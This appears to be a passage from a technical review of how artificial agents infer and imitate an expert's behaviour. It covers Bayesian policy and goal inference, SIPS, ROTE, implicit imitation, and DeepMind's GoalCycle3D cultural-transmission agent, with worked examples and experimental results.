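In DeepMind's GoalCycle3D, the learner needs to infer the order in which the expert visits the spheres. A cyclic order has no beginning, so n spheres have (n − 1)! possible orders. Four spheres have six: ABCD, ABDC, ACBD, ACDB, ADBC and ADCB. Each order defines a candidate policy that always goes to the next sphere in that order. If anyone who sets off for a sphere reaches it, the sum in the update is 1 for the candidates that agree with an observed step and 0 for the others.

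After the learner sees the expert go from A to B, two candidate orders remain, ABCD and ABDC, each with a probability of 50%. If the expert then goes from B to C, only ABCD remains. With five spheres, the number of candidates falls from 24 to 6, then to 2, then to 1. With n spheres, the learner knows the order after n − 2 steps.

A learner without an expert has to guess the order of the spheres. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* gives the chance of guessing correctly as 2/(n − 1)! for n spheres, counting the reverse order, which earns the same reward. That is one in three with four spheres and one in 12 with five. DeepMind's agent had no list of possible orders and had to acquire its own method through training, but because there are so few orders, it needs to see only a few of the expert's steps.

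### When the expert makes mistakes

Now suppose the expert goes to the correct sphere only 80% of the time, and to each of the other two 10% of the time. Each step multiplies a candidate's probability by 0.8 if the step agrees with it and by 0.1 if not, before renormalising. The odds of a candidate that agrees with the step, relative to one that doesn't, therefore rise eightfold, and no candidate's probability ever reaches zero.

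If the expert goes from A to B to C to D without a mistake, the probability of ABCD rises to 40%, 77% and 95%. In the table, the true order is again ABCD, but the expert mistakenly goes from B to D on its second step.

| Step observed | ABCD | ABDC | Other four orders together |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 17% | 17% | 67% |
| A to B | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| B to D (a slip) | 10% | 77% | 13% |
| D to A | 33% | 33% | 34% |
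| A to B | 47% | 47% | 6% |
| B to C | 87% | 11% | 2% |
| C to D | 98% | 1.5% | 0.2% |

The slip delays the learner by about three steps. A learner that assumed a perfect expert would be certain of ABDC after two steps, and the third step would rule that out too. All its probabilities would then be zero, and it could not renormalise them.

### Policy, goal or reward

The learner could also try to infer why the expert behaves as it does. In the sphere task there are six policies but only three reward rules, because each order earns the same reward as its reverse. A learner that infers the policy will go round in the same direction as the expert. One that infers only the reward rule has no reason to prefer that direction, and would fail the two-action test even if it had inferred the rule correctly.

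Inferring a policy directly requires the weakest assumptions about the expert. In *A Bayesian Approach to Policy Recognition and State Representation Learning*, Šošić, Zoubir and Koeppl allow the expert to be random or even incompetent. Their learner sees only states, so it alternates between guessing the hidden actions from its current policy estimate and re-estimating the policy from those guesses. It repeats this many times over a complete set of recordings, so it works offline. It generalizes to states the expert never visited by assuming that nearby states tend to share a policy.

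They tested this on an expert that circled the centre of a grid of 441 squares. The policy learner captured the behaviour, but two well-known methods that infer a reward function did not. Those methods assumed that the expert was trying to reach rewarding squares, and an expert that circles isn't trying to reach any particular square.

They then used experts that did maximise a reward attached to certain squares. One of the reward-based methods was the most accurate with few demonstrations, but the policy-based methods overtook it with many. Assuming that the expert is rational therefore helps most when the assumption is true and data is scarce, as it always is for a learner that meets an expert once.

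A goal or a reward function also carries over better to new situations. If a storm washes away half the tussocks, a list of the woman's steps no longer works, but a walker who knows she was heading for the gate can plan another route. A reward function carries over even better than a goal because it can include trade-offs, such as how much farther she would walk to keep her feet dry. But it is harder to infer. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, makes every policy optimal and therefore fits any behaviour, so the learner needs further assumptions to rule out such explanations.

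A policy can also carry over if the learner describes it in the right terms, such as the order of the spheres' colours rather than a series of compass directions.

### Working backwards from a goal

In inverse planning, the learner infers the expert's goal by looking for one that would make the observed behaviour sensible. The learner works out how an agent with each possible goal would act, which gives a candidate policy for each goal, and then updates the probabilities of these candidates as before.

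*Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) uses a common formula for turning a goal into a policy. Let C(a) be the cost of the cheapest plan that achieves goal g and begins with action a. The probability of the action is then

π_g(a|s) = exp(−β·C(a)) / Σ exp(−β·C(a')),

where the sum runs over all the available actions a'. The number β controls how reliably the agent picks the cheaper option. At zero it chooses at random, and as β grows it comes close to always choosing the best action. Agents that follow this formula are called Boltzmann-rational. (The full version uses the state that the agent believes it is in, which may be wrong.)

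Suppose the woman can step to a tussock on her left or one on her right. The gate is 10 steps from the left tussock and 12 from the right, and the lost sheep is 11 steps from either. With β = 1, a woman heading for the gate steps left 88% of the time, and a woman looking for the sheep steps left half the time. If the walker thought the two goals equally likely, seeing her step left raises the probability that she is heading for the gate from 50% to 64%.

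The formula treats mistakes as random lapses, but people also make mistakes because they plan only part of the way ahead. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) therefore models the expert as a planner that searches for a limited time, carries out the partial plan it has found, and plans again when that plan runs out or something unexpected happens. The paper's learner, SIPS, needs to observe only states. It keeps a collection of hypotheses, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan. When a new state arrives, SIPS extends the plans that have run out and gives more weight to the hypotheses that fit the state.

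In one maze, an agent had to collect keys and unlock doors to reach one of three gems. In one run, the agent picked up a key, set off, and then turned back for a second key. When it turned back, human observers and SIPS both switched their guess from the yellow gem to the blue one. A learner that assumed Boltzmann-rationality kept favouring the yellow gem because it treated the reversal as random. Over ten runs, the average guesses of eight people correlated at 0.89 with those of SIPS and at 0.51 with those of the Boltzmann-rational learner.

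Given a quarter of the agent's path in the maze, SIPS ranked the correct gem first 74% of the time. The standard Boltzmann method, which computes a full policy for every goal in advance, did not finish within its limit and scored 33%, no better than guessing. It also averaged 154 seconds per step, compared with 0.86 for SIPS. On a taxi task with only 125 states, the standard method could finish, and it reached 92% after three-quarters of the path, compared with 67% for SIPS.

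These comparisons favour SIPS somewhat, because Zhi-Xuan and colleagues generated the imperfect paths with the same planning model that SIPS assumes. Their tests on other agents are more informative. Three-quarters of the way through paths from five human players, SIPS identified the goal 79% of the time in the maze and 73% of the time in a task where players used blocks to spell one of five possible words. When the agents in the block task planned with a much cruder rule than SIPS assumes, its accuracy fell from 87% to 43%.

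### Using transitions without explaining them

A learner that already knows its own rewards may not need to infer the expert's policy or goal. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning through Implicit Imitation* (Price and Boutilier, 2011) describes a learner that knows the reward in every state but not the effects of its own actions. It counts the expert's transitions between states to estimate P_E(s'|s), the left-hand side of the mixture equation. It uses this estimate directly, without separating the policy from the dynamics.

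Ordinarily, the value V(s) of a state is its reward plus the discounted value of what follows the best action. Price and Boutilier add one more option, which is to do whatever the expert did:

V(s) = R(s) + γ · max{ max over a of Σ T(s'|s,a)·V(s'), Σ P_E(s'|s)·V(s') },

where both sums run over the next states s'. The extra option is legitimate if the learner has some action with the same effect as the expert's, even if it can't yet tell which one. For example, if reaching the gate is worth 1 and γ is 0.9, a walker who has seen the woman go straight from a certain tussock to the gate can value that tussock at 0.9 without knowing how she did it. He then has a reason to go there and find out. To copy her at that point, he chooses whichever of his own actions seems to have the most similar effects.

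Price and Boutilier tested this in a maze on a 25-by-25 grid, where the shortest route took 133 steps and 10% of moves did not go as intended. The learner that watched an expert reliably found the goal after about 20,000 steps, compared with about 200,000 for one that learned alone. In another maze, the expert had a different goal from the learner, but its route included a shortcut lined with squares that sent any agent back to the start. Learners first found a longer, safer route. The one that had watched the expert then learned the shortcut and almost doubled the rate at which it reached its own goal.

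The method can mislead a learner that knows little about the expert. In a third test, valuable squares lay behind obstacles, and the expert never went near them. The learner initially assumed that the expert's unknown action might lead anywhere nearby, including onto those squares, so it kept going back to try to reach them. Price and Boutilier fixed this by having the learner ignore its model of the expert wherever its own experience was more reliable. A learner can also get stuck when the expert can take actions that the learner can't.

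Implicit imitation speeds up trial and error, but 20,000 steps is still far longer than a single encounter. The learner also has to observe the expert's full state and know its own rewards, which the agents in GoalCycle3D do not.

Tow, Sünderhauf and colleagues also avoid naming the expert's action in *What Would You Do?* (2017). One network predicts how a table-top would look after a person's next move, and others predict how it would look after each of a robot's possible moves. The robot chooses the move whose predicted picture is closest to the one predicted for the person. All the networks were trained beforehand on recordings, so the robot learns nothing new about the person as it acts.

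### Rules and programs

Candidates can also be simple rules that link what an agent perceives to what it does. *Skill Acquisition through Program-Level Imitation in a Real-Time Domain* (Wood and Bryson, 2007) describes COIL, a system for program-level imitation, which means copying how a skill is organised rather than each exact movement. COIL learns these rules by watching a human play the shooting game Unreal Tournament and looking for perceptions and actions that occur together more often than chance would explain.

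In the first task the player collected health vials. COIL distinguished four situations, in which the nearest vial was to the left, ahead, to the right or out of sight. It could link each situation to one of six actions or to none, which gives 7⁴ = 2,401 possible policies. (Wood and Bryson give 16,384, which is 4⁷.) Only four of these complete the task. After 60 seconds of watching, COIL learned a fully correct policy in 14 of 30 trials. It got three situations right in another 14 trials and two right in the other 2 trials, so on average it got 85% of the situations right.

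A standard decision-tree program later scored 100% on the same recordings, so the recordings contained enough information and COIL had failed to use some of it. Both programs had a lot of help, because Wood and Bryson had chosen the situations and actions, the two characters had identical bodies, and the learner followed the expert closely enough to see much the same things. Wood and Bryson acknowledge that they themselves had largely solved the problem of matching actions.

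*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces ROTE, a method that generates the candidates with a language model instead of having people write them by hand. The language model reads a record of what an agent did and writes many short Python programs that might explain it. ROTE then weights the programs by Bayes' rule. If a program predicts an action, that action gets a probability of 1 − ε and the other actions share ε, just as the expert in the sphere example had an 80% chance of going to the correct sphere. ROTE can replace unlikely programs with new ones as it goes.

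Jha and colleagues tested ROTE on agents that followed ten hand-written scripts in a grid world, such as patrolling or collecting green blocks, and on ten people who acted out the same scripts. ROTE predicted their next actions more accurately than three other methods, including one based on inverse planning. Its average accuracy did not differ significantly from that of 25 human predictors. ROTE did better on repetitive patterns, but the human predictors were much better at recognising a clockwise patrol or an attempt to move all the pink blocks to a corner.

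ROTE's programs also worked in new environments. After 20 steps in one grid, the researchers moved the agent to another and tested predictions of its next ten actions. ROTE was less accurate than in the original grid but still beat the other methods, even though it had not seen the agent act in the new one. A program such as "patrol anticlockwise" describes a policy in terms that still apply in the new grid, so it can generalise without referring to what the agent wants.

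ROTE receives the agent's actions, which makes its task easier than DeepMind's, although in a simple grid world a learner that knew the dynamics could usually infer those actions.

### Handing the inference to a network

A neural network can learn to predict an agent's actions directly from observed behaviour. ToMnet (Rabinowitz and colleagues, 2018) trains on many agents so that it can predict what a new one will do from examples of its past behaviour. It needs no hand-written planner, but its internal representations don't correspond to anything as definite as a goal.

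In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) tried to combine the two approaches. Each simulated pedestrian walked to one of 24 places, had fixed preferences, and might wrongly believe that some places were closed. The network first had to estimate these preferences and beliefs, then use them with the current path to predict the destination. For instance, if a pedestrian had often gone to a café but recently stopped, the network could infer that she thought it had closed.

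This network predicted destinations better than one given only the current path, and better than one also given past walks but not trained to estimate preferences and beliefs. It did about as well as a third network that was trained to estimate them but didn't have to base its predictions on the estimates. When the team edited an estimated preference, the predicted destinations shifted sensibly, but editing beliefs had less clear-cut effects.

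Doering and colleagues trained the network on the pedestrians' true beliefs and preferences, which nobody can record for real people. They also treated an explicit Bayesian learner as a rough upper limit on performance, because it assumed that pedestrians took nearly the shortest path, which was true in the simulation. A network is most useful when nobody can write down an explicit model, or when computing with one would take too long.

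Other recent systems use a language model for one part of the Bayesian calculation. In *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models for Grounded Theory-of-Mind Reasoning On-The-Fly* (2025), the language model builds the model of the agent from a description of the situation. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human--Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), a robot has a list of structures that a person might be building. The language model predicts what the person would do for each one, and the robot compares these predictions with what the person does. *MindZero* (2026) instead trains a model to output both the hypotheses and their probabilities without an explicit calculation. This saves time, but the accuracy of the probabilities then depends on the training.

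### When the candidates are wrong

Bayes' rule compares candidates only with each other, so the learner can become almost certain of the best one even if none of them is right. Suppose an expert follows ABCD, except that from A it goes to B half the time and skips to C the other half. The learner with six candidates, which assumes the expert follows its policy 80% of the time, will become nearly certain of ABCD. It will then expect the expert to go from A to B 80% of the time, when the true figure is 50%.

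The learner could check how often its most probable candidate predicts the next step correctly. Here ABCD predicts six steps out of seven, or 86%, which is better than the 80% the learner expects, so only a separate check on the steps from A would reveal the problem. The learner could also add a candidate under which every next sphere is equally likely. This candidate will eventually become more probable than the best order if that order predicts fewer than about 58% of the steps, so it would catch large errors but miss this one.

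A longer list of candidates is more likely to include the right one, but takes more computation. Ten spheres have 362,880 cyclic orders, and 15 have about 87 billion. If a policy assigns one of four directions to each square of a ten-by-ten grid, there are about 10⁶⁰ candidates. Inverse planning may reduce these to a few goals, but the learner then has to plan for each goal. Methods such as SIPS and ROTE keep only a sample of the possibilities, and may discard the right one before the evidence for it arrives.

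With a better description, a learner can sometimes avoid listing 87 billion orders. If the expert never makes mistakes, the learner can remember which sphere followed which instead.

The update also assumes that the expert's policy stays the same. Suppose the expert completes five laps of ABCD (20 steps) and then reverses. The two directions have no steps in common, so each new step cancels the evidence from one old step, and the learner needs 20 more steps before it considers the two orders equally likely.

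To adapt faster, the learner can allow for a small chance, h, that the expert has just switched to a random candidate. Before each update, it replaces every wᵢ with (1 − h)·wᵢ + h/N, where N is the number of candidates. With h = 5% and six candidates, the reversed order becomes the leading candidate on the third step after the change. However, the learner can never be as sure of any candidate, and it reacts more strongly to slips, because the first step of a new policy looks exactly like a mistake in the old one.

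## Can reinforcement learning produce an agent that imitates within one episode?

In most of the methods above, a designer wrote the rule the learner uses to revise its guesses. Reinforcement learning might produce such a rule without a designer. If an agent gets more reward when it makes use of an expert, training should strengthen whatever habits of watching, following and remembering lead to the extra reward. Three research groups tried this between 2017 and 2023, and none of them rewarded the agent for copying itself.

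### Following a teacher to a hidden goal

In *Observational Learning by Reinforcement Learning*, Borsa, Munos and colleagues (2017) put a learner and a teacher in a grid world with two rooms. In each episode, the goal was in one of the rooms' eight corners, and the teacher always had access to its location. The learner saw a map of the rooms that showed its own position and, in some versions, the teacher, the goal or both. The learner earned reward only for reaching the goal, and the teacher acted independently of the learner.

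When the learner could see the goal, the teacher made no difference to how fast it learned or how well it did in the end. When the goal was hidden, a learner on its own had to go from corner to corner. A learner with a teacher did no better at first, but eventually learned to get close to the teacher and follow it. Agents trained this way could also follow the teacher to new goals in a world of nine rooms, without further training.

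The agents could only follow the teacher. Without it, they would go to a goal they could already see, but otherwise they waited in their starting room. Borsa and colleagues fixed this by hiding the teacher during training, with a probability that rose in steps from 25% to 100%. The agent could then reach goals without the teacher, but only because it had slowly learned the layout of the rooms in its weights. It still could not watch a new demonstration and repeat it after the teacher had gone.

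In a longer version of *Observational Learning by Reinforcement Learning*, Borsa, Heess and colleagues (2019) found that agents learned to use a teacher in whatever way increased their reward, which did not always mean copying it. In one test, the learner had four diagonal moves that the teacher lacked. The learner used them more than half the time, so it was following the teacher without copying its actions. In a physics simulation with two bodies, a rolling ball and a four-legged walker, the walker found the goal sooner when it had a teacher to stay close to. In another test, two fruits looked the same to the learner, and the one that rewarded the teacher penalised the learner. A learner with memory worked out which fruit the teacher was heading for and went to the other one.

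### Experts with no secrets

The experts in *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* were more skilled than the learner but, unlike Borsa's teacher, had no extra information. Ndousse and colleagues used a game called Goal Cycle, played on a 13-by-13 grid with three identical-looking tiles. An agent earned +1 for its first tile and for each later tile in the correct order, and lost 1.5 for a wrong one. The learner saw an image of part of the grid, and an expert was not always in view. Agents changed colour from red to blue as they collected reward, so a learner could see which ones were doing well.

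Ordinary reinforcement learning failed here, and the mathematics shows why. A common method, the policy gradient, changes the network's weights in the direction

Σ ∇ log π(a_t|s_t) · R_t,

where R_t is the reward the agent collects after step t. The method makes an action more likely in proportion to the reward that followed it. Suppose a novice watches a flawless demonstration but earns nothing itself during that episode. Every R_t is then zero, so the sum is zero and the demonstration leaves no trace in the weights.

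Ndousse and colleagues therefore also trained the network to predict the next image, an extra training target called an auxiliary loss. The network can learn from its prediction errors even when there is no reward, and it has to predict what an expert will do in order to predict an image that includes the expert.

Agents trained alone and agents trained beside experts without the auxiliary prediction loss all learned to stop after one tile, which gave them a safe score of 1. With the loss, most training runs produced agents that outscored their experts. These agents waited while an expert incurred the penalties for finding the order, and then followed it. The remaining runs failed completely, so an average over runs would describe neither outcome.

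The successful agents could also follow new experts in a version with four tiles, where the original experts scored well below zero. But the agents came to depend on having an expert present. One agent's score without experts began to fall after about 500,000 episodes, as it stopped exploring on its own. When the researchers removed the experts from three-quarters of its episodes, it could still both follow experts and explore alone.

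In this training, an expert was present for either all or none of an episode, so the agents were never rewarded for remembering a demonstration after the expert had left. Unsurprisingly, they did not learn to do it.

### GoalCycle3D

Bhoopchand and colleagues at DeepMind moved the game into a simulated physical world, GoalCycle3D, and had the expert come and go during the episode. Each world is a square of uneven ground, 16 to 37 metres across, with obstacles to walk round, jump over or crouch under. The positions of the coloured spheres and the correct order for entering them change each episode. A player that enters a wrong sphere loses a point and continues as if that sphere were its first.

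The score depends a good deal on the order in which the spheres are visited. In one game with four spheres, a scripted player that went back and forth between two neighbouring spheres averaged 1.2 points. One that cycled through three averaged 8.6, and one that cycled through all four averaged 20.4. The chance of guessing a correct order for n spheres is 2/(n − 1)!, which equals 1 when there are three, so the team always used at least four.

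During training, the expert is a scripted program that is given the order and controls the same kind of avatar as the agent. The agent perceives the world through a simulated laser scanner with 196 rays. Each ray returns the type of object it hits, the distance to it and, for a sphere, its colour. The agent also receives its latest reward, but it is not given the order.

### Why the order has to be hidden

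*Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* argues that reward alone could not teach an agent to copy if the agent could see everything that mattered. The argument assumes that the expert does not affect the learner's reward and that the learner is tabular, meaning it keeps a separate estimate for every action in every state and so does not generalize between similar states.

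The team makes the argument in words, but it can be written out. Let x stand for everything that determines the learner's reward, including its own position and the correct order, and let y be the expert's position. Assume also, as Borsa and colleagues did, that the expert does not get in the learner's way. The value of taking action a is then

Q(x, y, a) = R(x, a) + γ · Σ P(x'|x, a) · P_E(y'|y) · max Q(x', y', a'),

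where the sum runs over the possible next values x' and y', and the maximum over the next action a'. Suppose the values on the right do not depend on y'. The probabilities P_E(y'|y) then add up to 1 and drop out, so the value on the left does not depend on y either. A set of values that ignores the expert therefore satisfies the equation. When γ is less than 1 the equation has only one solution, so this is it. Wherever the expert stands, the best action is the same.

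Borsa's learners behaved as this predicts when they could see the goal, even though they used networks and not tables.

Now suppose the order is hidden, and a learner in a game with four spheres has just entered its first sphere, A. Either of A's two neighbours in the order would be correct next, so a random guess among the other three spheres earns +1 two times in three and −1 otherwise, an average of 1/3. A learner that has seen a reliable expert go from A to B can go to B and earn +1. The expert's movements now carry information about the reward, so an agent that uses them will score higher.

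The argument is about what an agent has reason to do once it is trained. While an agent is still learning, watching an expert can help even if the agent sees the whole state. Price and Boutilier's implicit imitators saw the whole state and learned a maze much faster by watching an expert, because their designers had written the expert's transitions into the value equation. Once the imitators knew the maze, they no longer needed the expert.

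### The training recipe

The agent learns by an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, with its own score as the reward. The team added four components and named the result MEDAL-ADR after the components' initials.

The agent's network has a memory, an LSTM, which carries 512 numbers from each step to the next and revises them as observations arrive.

At every step, the expert has a small probability of vanishing, or of reappearing if it has already vanished. Depending on the training settings, this happens between 2 and 40 times on average in an episode of 1,800 steps. While the expert is hidden, an agent that cannot find the order by itself can score well only by remembering what it saw, so training rewards it for remembering.

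DeepMind's auxiliary loss trains the network to predict the expert's current position relative to the agent, and does not apply while the expert is hidden. DeepMind also tried predicting past and future positions, but predicting the current one worked best. Ndousse's network, by contrast, had to predict a whole image, most of which had nothing to do with the expert.

Finally, the tasks become harder as the agent improves. The team controls seven features of the task, including the size of the world, the density of obstacles and the expert's speed, and draws the value of each from a range. Automatic domain randomisation, the ADR in the name, widens a range when the agent's CT (the cultural transmission metric defined earlier) at the edge of that range rises above 0.85, and narrows it when CT falls below 0.75. By the formula (3f + r)/4, an agent that follows perfectly but remembers nothing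 has a CT of exactly 0.75. To get above 0.85, a perfect follower must also keep more than 40% of its scoring rate after the expert leaves, so an agent that only follows will never reach the harder tasks.

Training the best agent took more than 300 hours at roughly four million steps an hour, or about 1.2 billion steps.

### How can fixed weights learn anything?

After training, the team freezes the network's weights, θ. The memory, h, goes on changing:

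h_t = F_θ(h_{t−1}, o_t), and the agent draws its action from π_θ(a|h_t),

where o_t is what the agent observes at step t. Two copies of the agent with the same weights will act differently if they have watched different experts, because their memories will differ.

The Bayesian learner in the previous section worked in much the same way, using a fixed rule to revise the candidates' probabilities. In DeepMind's agent, the weights correspond to the rule and the memory to the probabilities. No one specified which facts about the expert the network should store. Over a great many episodes with different orders, training kept the weights that stored useful facts because they led to more reward.

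This is a form of meta-learning, or learning to learn. Bhoopchand and colleagues say that such training builds an approximately Bayes-optimal procedure into the agent's weights. They cite earlier experiments on other agents trained this way, but did not compare their own agent with an explicit Bayesian learner. That comparison would be easy in this task, because four spheres allow only six orders. Researchers could check, for instance, whether the agent needs more than two of the expert's steps to settle on an order, and whether a mistake by the expert delays it as much as Bayes' rule predicts.

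### Taking the recipe apart

To find out which ingredients mattered, the team removed them and trained the agent again, averaging results over ten random seeds. The first four rows of the table come from worlds with five spheres and almost no obstacles, and the last two from more complicated worlds.

| What the team removed | Result |
|---|---|
| The expert, and with it everything that depends on an expert | The agent avoided the spheres and scored zero |
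| Memory | It scored zero |
| Predicting the expert's position | It treated the expert as background noise and scored zero |
| The expert's absences | It learned to follow, and did so sooner, but could not continue alone |
| The whole range of difficulty, leaving only the hardest worlds | It hardly learned |
| The gradual widening, leaving the full range from the start | It did well on only some tasks |

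Bhoopchand and colleagues call the list minimal, which is right for this task and learning algorithm, but not every agent needs all of it. Borsa's learners followed a teacher without predicting its position, in a grid with very few other things to look at. Bhoopchand and colleagues accept that the position loss might be unnecessary in a simple enough world or with a stronger algorithm. They are more confident that the expert must sometimes be absent during training, because agents trained without these absences had failed to learn recall even on a grid.

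### Following, remembering, then doing without

In an easy version of the task, with four spheres, an empty world and no widening of the range, training went through four phases. At first the agent learned to move about and scored little. Then it learned to follow the expert, and its CT rose to 0.75. Next it learned to continue after the expert vanished, and CT approached 1. In the last phase CT fell back towards 0 while the score kept rising, because the agent had learned to find the correct cycle by itself by trying spheres and noting the rewards. It outperformed the expert, which walked to the centre of each sphere when touching the edge was enough.

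An agent trained without an expert never reached this last phase. It had learned to leave the spheres alone, so it never earned the rewards it needed to learn to experiment. The other agent earned many rewards by following an expert, and it learned to experiment from that experience. This may be the more valuable result for tasks that nobody can demonstrate when the agent is in use.

The team wanted to study imitation, however, so it avoided the last phase when training its best agent. It did this by widening the range of tasks, so that working alone remained too hard to be worthwhile. The best agent therefore relies on experts partly because of its training schedule.

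### How well did the finished agent imitate?

The recall test lasted ten periods of 900 steps each. The expert was present only in the first, and nothing in the world was reset afterwards. An agent trained with the expert always present failed as soon as the expert left. The full agent kept scoring well for several periods, although its training episodes had lasted only two.

The agent's perfect match with the expert's direction in the two-action test, mentioned earlier, held for every correct cycle it completed over 1,000 trials.

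The 2022 preprint also tests the agent with experts whose movements are partly random, a kind it had not met in training. With up to 30% noise, the agent could work out the path and repeat it after the expert had gone. With up to 50%, it could succeed while the expert was present but could not remember the path afterwards. Above 50%, the expert's behaviour was too poor to be useful.

The team also tested the agent with recordings of a human expert. A team member who knew the correct order played each test task alone, and the researchers replayed the recorded path beside the agent. The human took a few seconds to start moving and never walked exactly the same lap twice, unlike the scripted experts. The agent reached a CT of 0.85 in empty worlds with four spheres, and a lower CT with five. The recordings could not react to the agent or collide with it. They also came from a single person, so,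 as Bhoopchand and colleagues say, they do not support statistical claims about people in general.

The agent was weaker in larger and rougher worlds. Where the ground and the obstacles were both harder than anything in training, it could follow the expert almost perfectly but did not remember the path. One likely reason is that a lap takes longer in such a world, so the agent has to remember more for longer. It remembered every kind of layout with five spheres, the number used in training. With six, it remembered the simplest layouts, but when the path crossed itself many times it could follow the expert without remembering the path.

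### What did the agent infer?

The DeepMind team recorded the 512 numbers in the agent's memory at each step of 200 episodes and trained a simple classifier to tell from them whether the expert was present. The classifier relied almost entirely on a few of the numbers, which change sharply when the expert leaves. The team calls these social neurons. To check their role, the team replaced either these neurons or all the others with random values and measured how well the classifier still did. In an agent trained without the position loss, no neuron stood out in this way.

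Another neuron is active while the agent is inside a sphere, whether or not the expert is present and whether the sphere brings a reward or a penalty.

These neurons track whether there is anybody to follow and when the agent has arrived somewhere, but the agent needs other information to decide where to go next. Whatever it remembers of the demonstration must be elsewhere in its memory, and the team did not find it. The random replacements also changed only the classifier's input, so they do not show how the agent would behave without its social neurons.

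The agent's behaviour is more informative, but as an earlier section explained, the tests do not distinguish a remembered path from a remembered order of colours. The agent could also remember a list of places, such as the sphere by the wall and then the one on the hill, and take any route between them. The noise test is some evidence against an exact replay of the path, since the agent was able to take a good route after watching an expert stagger about. But remembering places would explain that result as well as remembering colours would. Moving the spheres when the expert leaves, as the team proposes, would distinguish these two explanations.

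Even an agent that remembered the order of colours would have inferred only a small part of the expert's policy during the episode. The scripted experts it trained with all walked from sphere to sphere in a fixed cycle, and differed only in the order, their speed and when they were visible. Training could encode this shared behaviour in the agent's weights, so in a new episode the agent needed to find out only which of a few orders the expert was following. The agent still infers a policy online, but from a very short list supplied by training.

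The agent also probably did not work out the expert's actions. Following someone only requires seeing where they are and heading that way, and the position loss trains the network to track the expert's position. The agent had its own experience of walking and jumping, so if the expert jumped over a log, the agent could follow it to the log and then jump because the log was in the way. Borsa's learner with the diagonal moves shows that following can succeed even when the follower mostly uses actions its teacher lacks.

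In their preprint, Bhoopchand and colleagues set out to study imitation in the psychologist's sense, the copying of body movements, but they define fidelity in their task as reliably reproducing the expert's pattern of sphere visits. In Nehaniv and Dautenhahn's terms, that is a match of states with one subgoal per sphere, and it makes the agent a good emulator. An expert that hopped needlessly halfway between spheres would provide a better test of imitation. The hop would earn no reward, so an agent that hopped in the same places would be copying the movement. If only spheres are rewarded, the agent seems much more likely to skip the hop and copy only the destinations.

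The experiments show that reinforcement learning can produce an agent that learns a new sequence of destinations by watching an expert and then continues it alone, without changing its weights or having a record of the expert's actions. Bhoopchand and colleagues say that, as far as they know, no earlier agent had learned from reward to recall a demonstration observed in the third person.

### What the recipe takes for granted

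Bhoopchand and colleagues expect the method to work on other tasks that repeat a sequence of choices, such as cooking or navigation, but they have not tested this. They also list its requirements. The expert must be visible, the trainer must be able to remove it, and a program must be able to generate many varied tasks. The first reward must be easy to find, episodes must be short, all the goals must be in view, and their order must not change during an episode. The task must not require delicate movements or allow irreversible mistakes.

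Cooking does not meet several of these conditions. A cook cannot take salt back out of the soup, and the early steps of a recipe bring no reward until somebody tastes the result.

Another obstacle is that training requires good experts. In GoalCycle3D, the team could write an expert program with access to the answer. For most tasks worth learning, nobody can write such a program, and paying people to play for a billion steps would be far too expensive. The 2022 preprint suggests training in generations, with each generation of agents serving as experts for the next.

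### Agents that learn from earlier agents

Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024), who included one of the leaders of the DeepMind project, took up this idea in *Artificial Generational Intelligence*. They found Goal Cycle unsuitable because an agent that has discovered the order can only repeat it, so later generations have nothing to add. Their game, Goal Sequence, has a long sequence of goals that does not repeat. The agent plays on a seven-by-seven grid and sees only the nine squares in front of it. Their other two tasks were guessing a hidden string of digits and finding a short route between cities whose positions are partly hidden.

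In one version, the weights stay fixed and each generation passes on what it has found within its lifetime. The agents first train beside an oracle, a program that sees the whole state. They get K trials at each task, numbered k = 0 to K − 1, and the oracle is visible at each step of trial k with probability 1 − k/(K − 1). With five trials, the probabilities are 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% and 0%, so the agent must do the last trial alone. The researchers also corrupt some of the oracle's information so that an agent does better if it checks what it sees and explores a little for itself.

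At test time there is no oracle. The first generation explores, and then its best agent repeats its final trial while the next generation watches. The new agents gradually lose sight of this expert, as they did with the oracle in training, and the best of them becomes the expert for the following generation. Every new agent starts with an empty memory, so it can learn from the previous generation only by watching its behaviour.

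In the other version, each generation trains its weights from scratch alongside frozen members of the previous generation. On every task, agents that learned over generations outperformed agents with the same total experience in a single lifetime.

In this second version of Goal Sequence, the goals move between episodes but their order stays the same, so a memorised path would not help. An agent that succeeds must have learned the order, but it learns it slowly, in its weights. In the version with fixed weights, the goals never move, and the question about DeepMind's agent remains open there too.

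Cook and colleagues have reduced the need for experts but have not removed it, because their version with fixed weights still trains with an oracle. In their main experiments, they also choose which agent the next generation will watch, whereas an agent outside these experiments would have to judge for itself who was worth watching.

### Where it has not worked

*An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning* (2025) reports a failed attempt to do this. The researchers trained experts by reinforcement learning in an open-world game with many achievements, then trained new agents beside them. The experts averaged about 16 achievements per episode. New agents did equally well whether they saw an expert throughout, for half of the episode or not at all. CT was −0.056 in one version and −0.010 in another, indistinguishable from zero in each case. Adding an auxiliary loss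 like Ndousse's did not help.

The argument about hidden information suggests an explanation. These experts had learned the game by themselves, and the new agents could do the same, so they would gain hardly any extra reward from watching an expert. Similarly, when Ndousse and colleagues removed the penalty for wrong tiles on their grid, agents could learn by trial and error without being penalized, and they did not come to rely on experts. If this explanation is right, putting learners and experts together in a richer world will not be enough to produce imitation. The designer also has to ensure that the expert knows something the learner cannot easily discover alone.

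Some recent work does not assume there is an expert. *Exploiting Expertise of Non-Expert and Diverse Agents in Social Bandit Learning* (2026) studies learners facing slot-machine problems that may be new to everyone, without assuming that anyone has hidden information.

Other researchers have gone back to writing part of the inference by hand. Shukla, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Social Learning*, combine a Bayesian learner, which quickly updates its beliefs about the current agent, with a slower process that learns what types of agent there are. The combination addresses two weaknesses of earlier approaches: the Bayesian learners in the previous section needed a list of candidates, and DeepMind's agent needed a billion steps of training. In tests on twelve small games, the method lost less than the other online methods once the other player changed its behaviour. Shukla and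 colleagues also found that a model can predict another agent well and still be a poor guide to action when that agent changes. However, the games have only three moves per player, and the learner has to respond well to the other player, not carry on its behaviour after it has left.

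## How do learners use recordings that show no actions?

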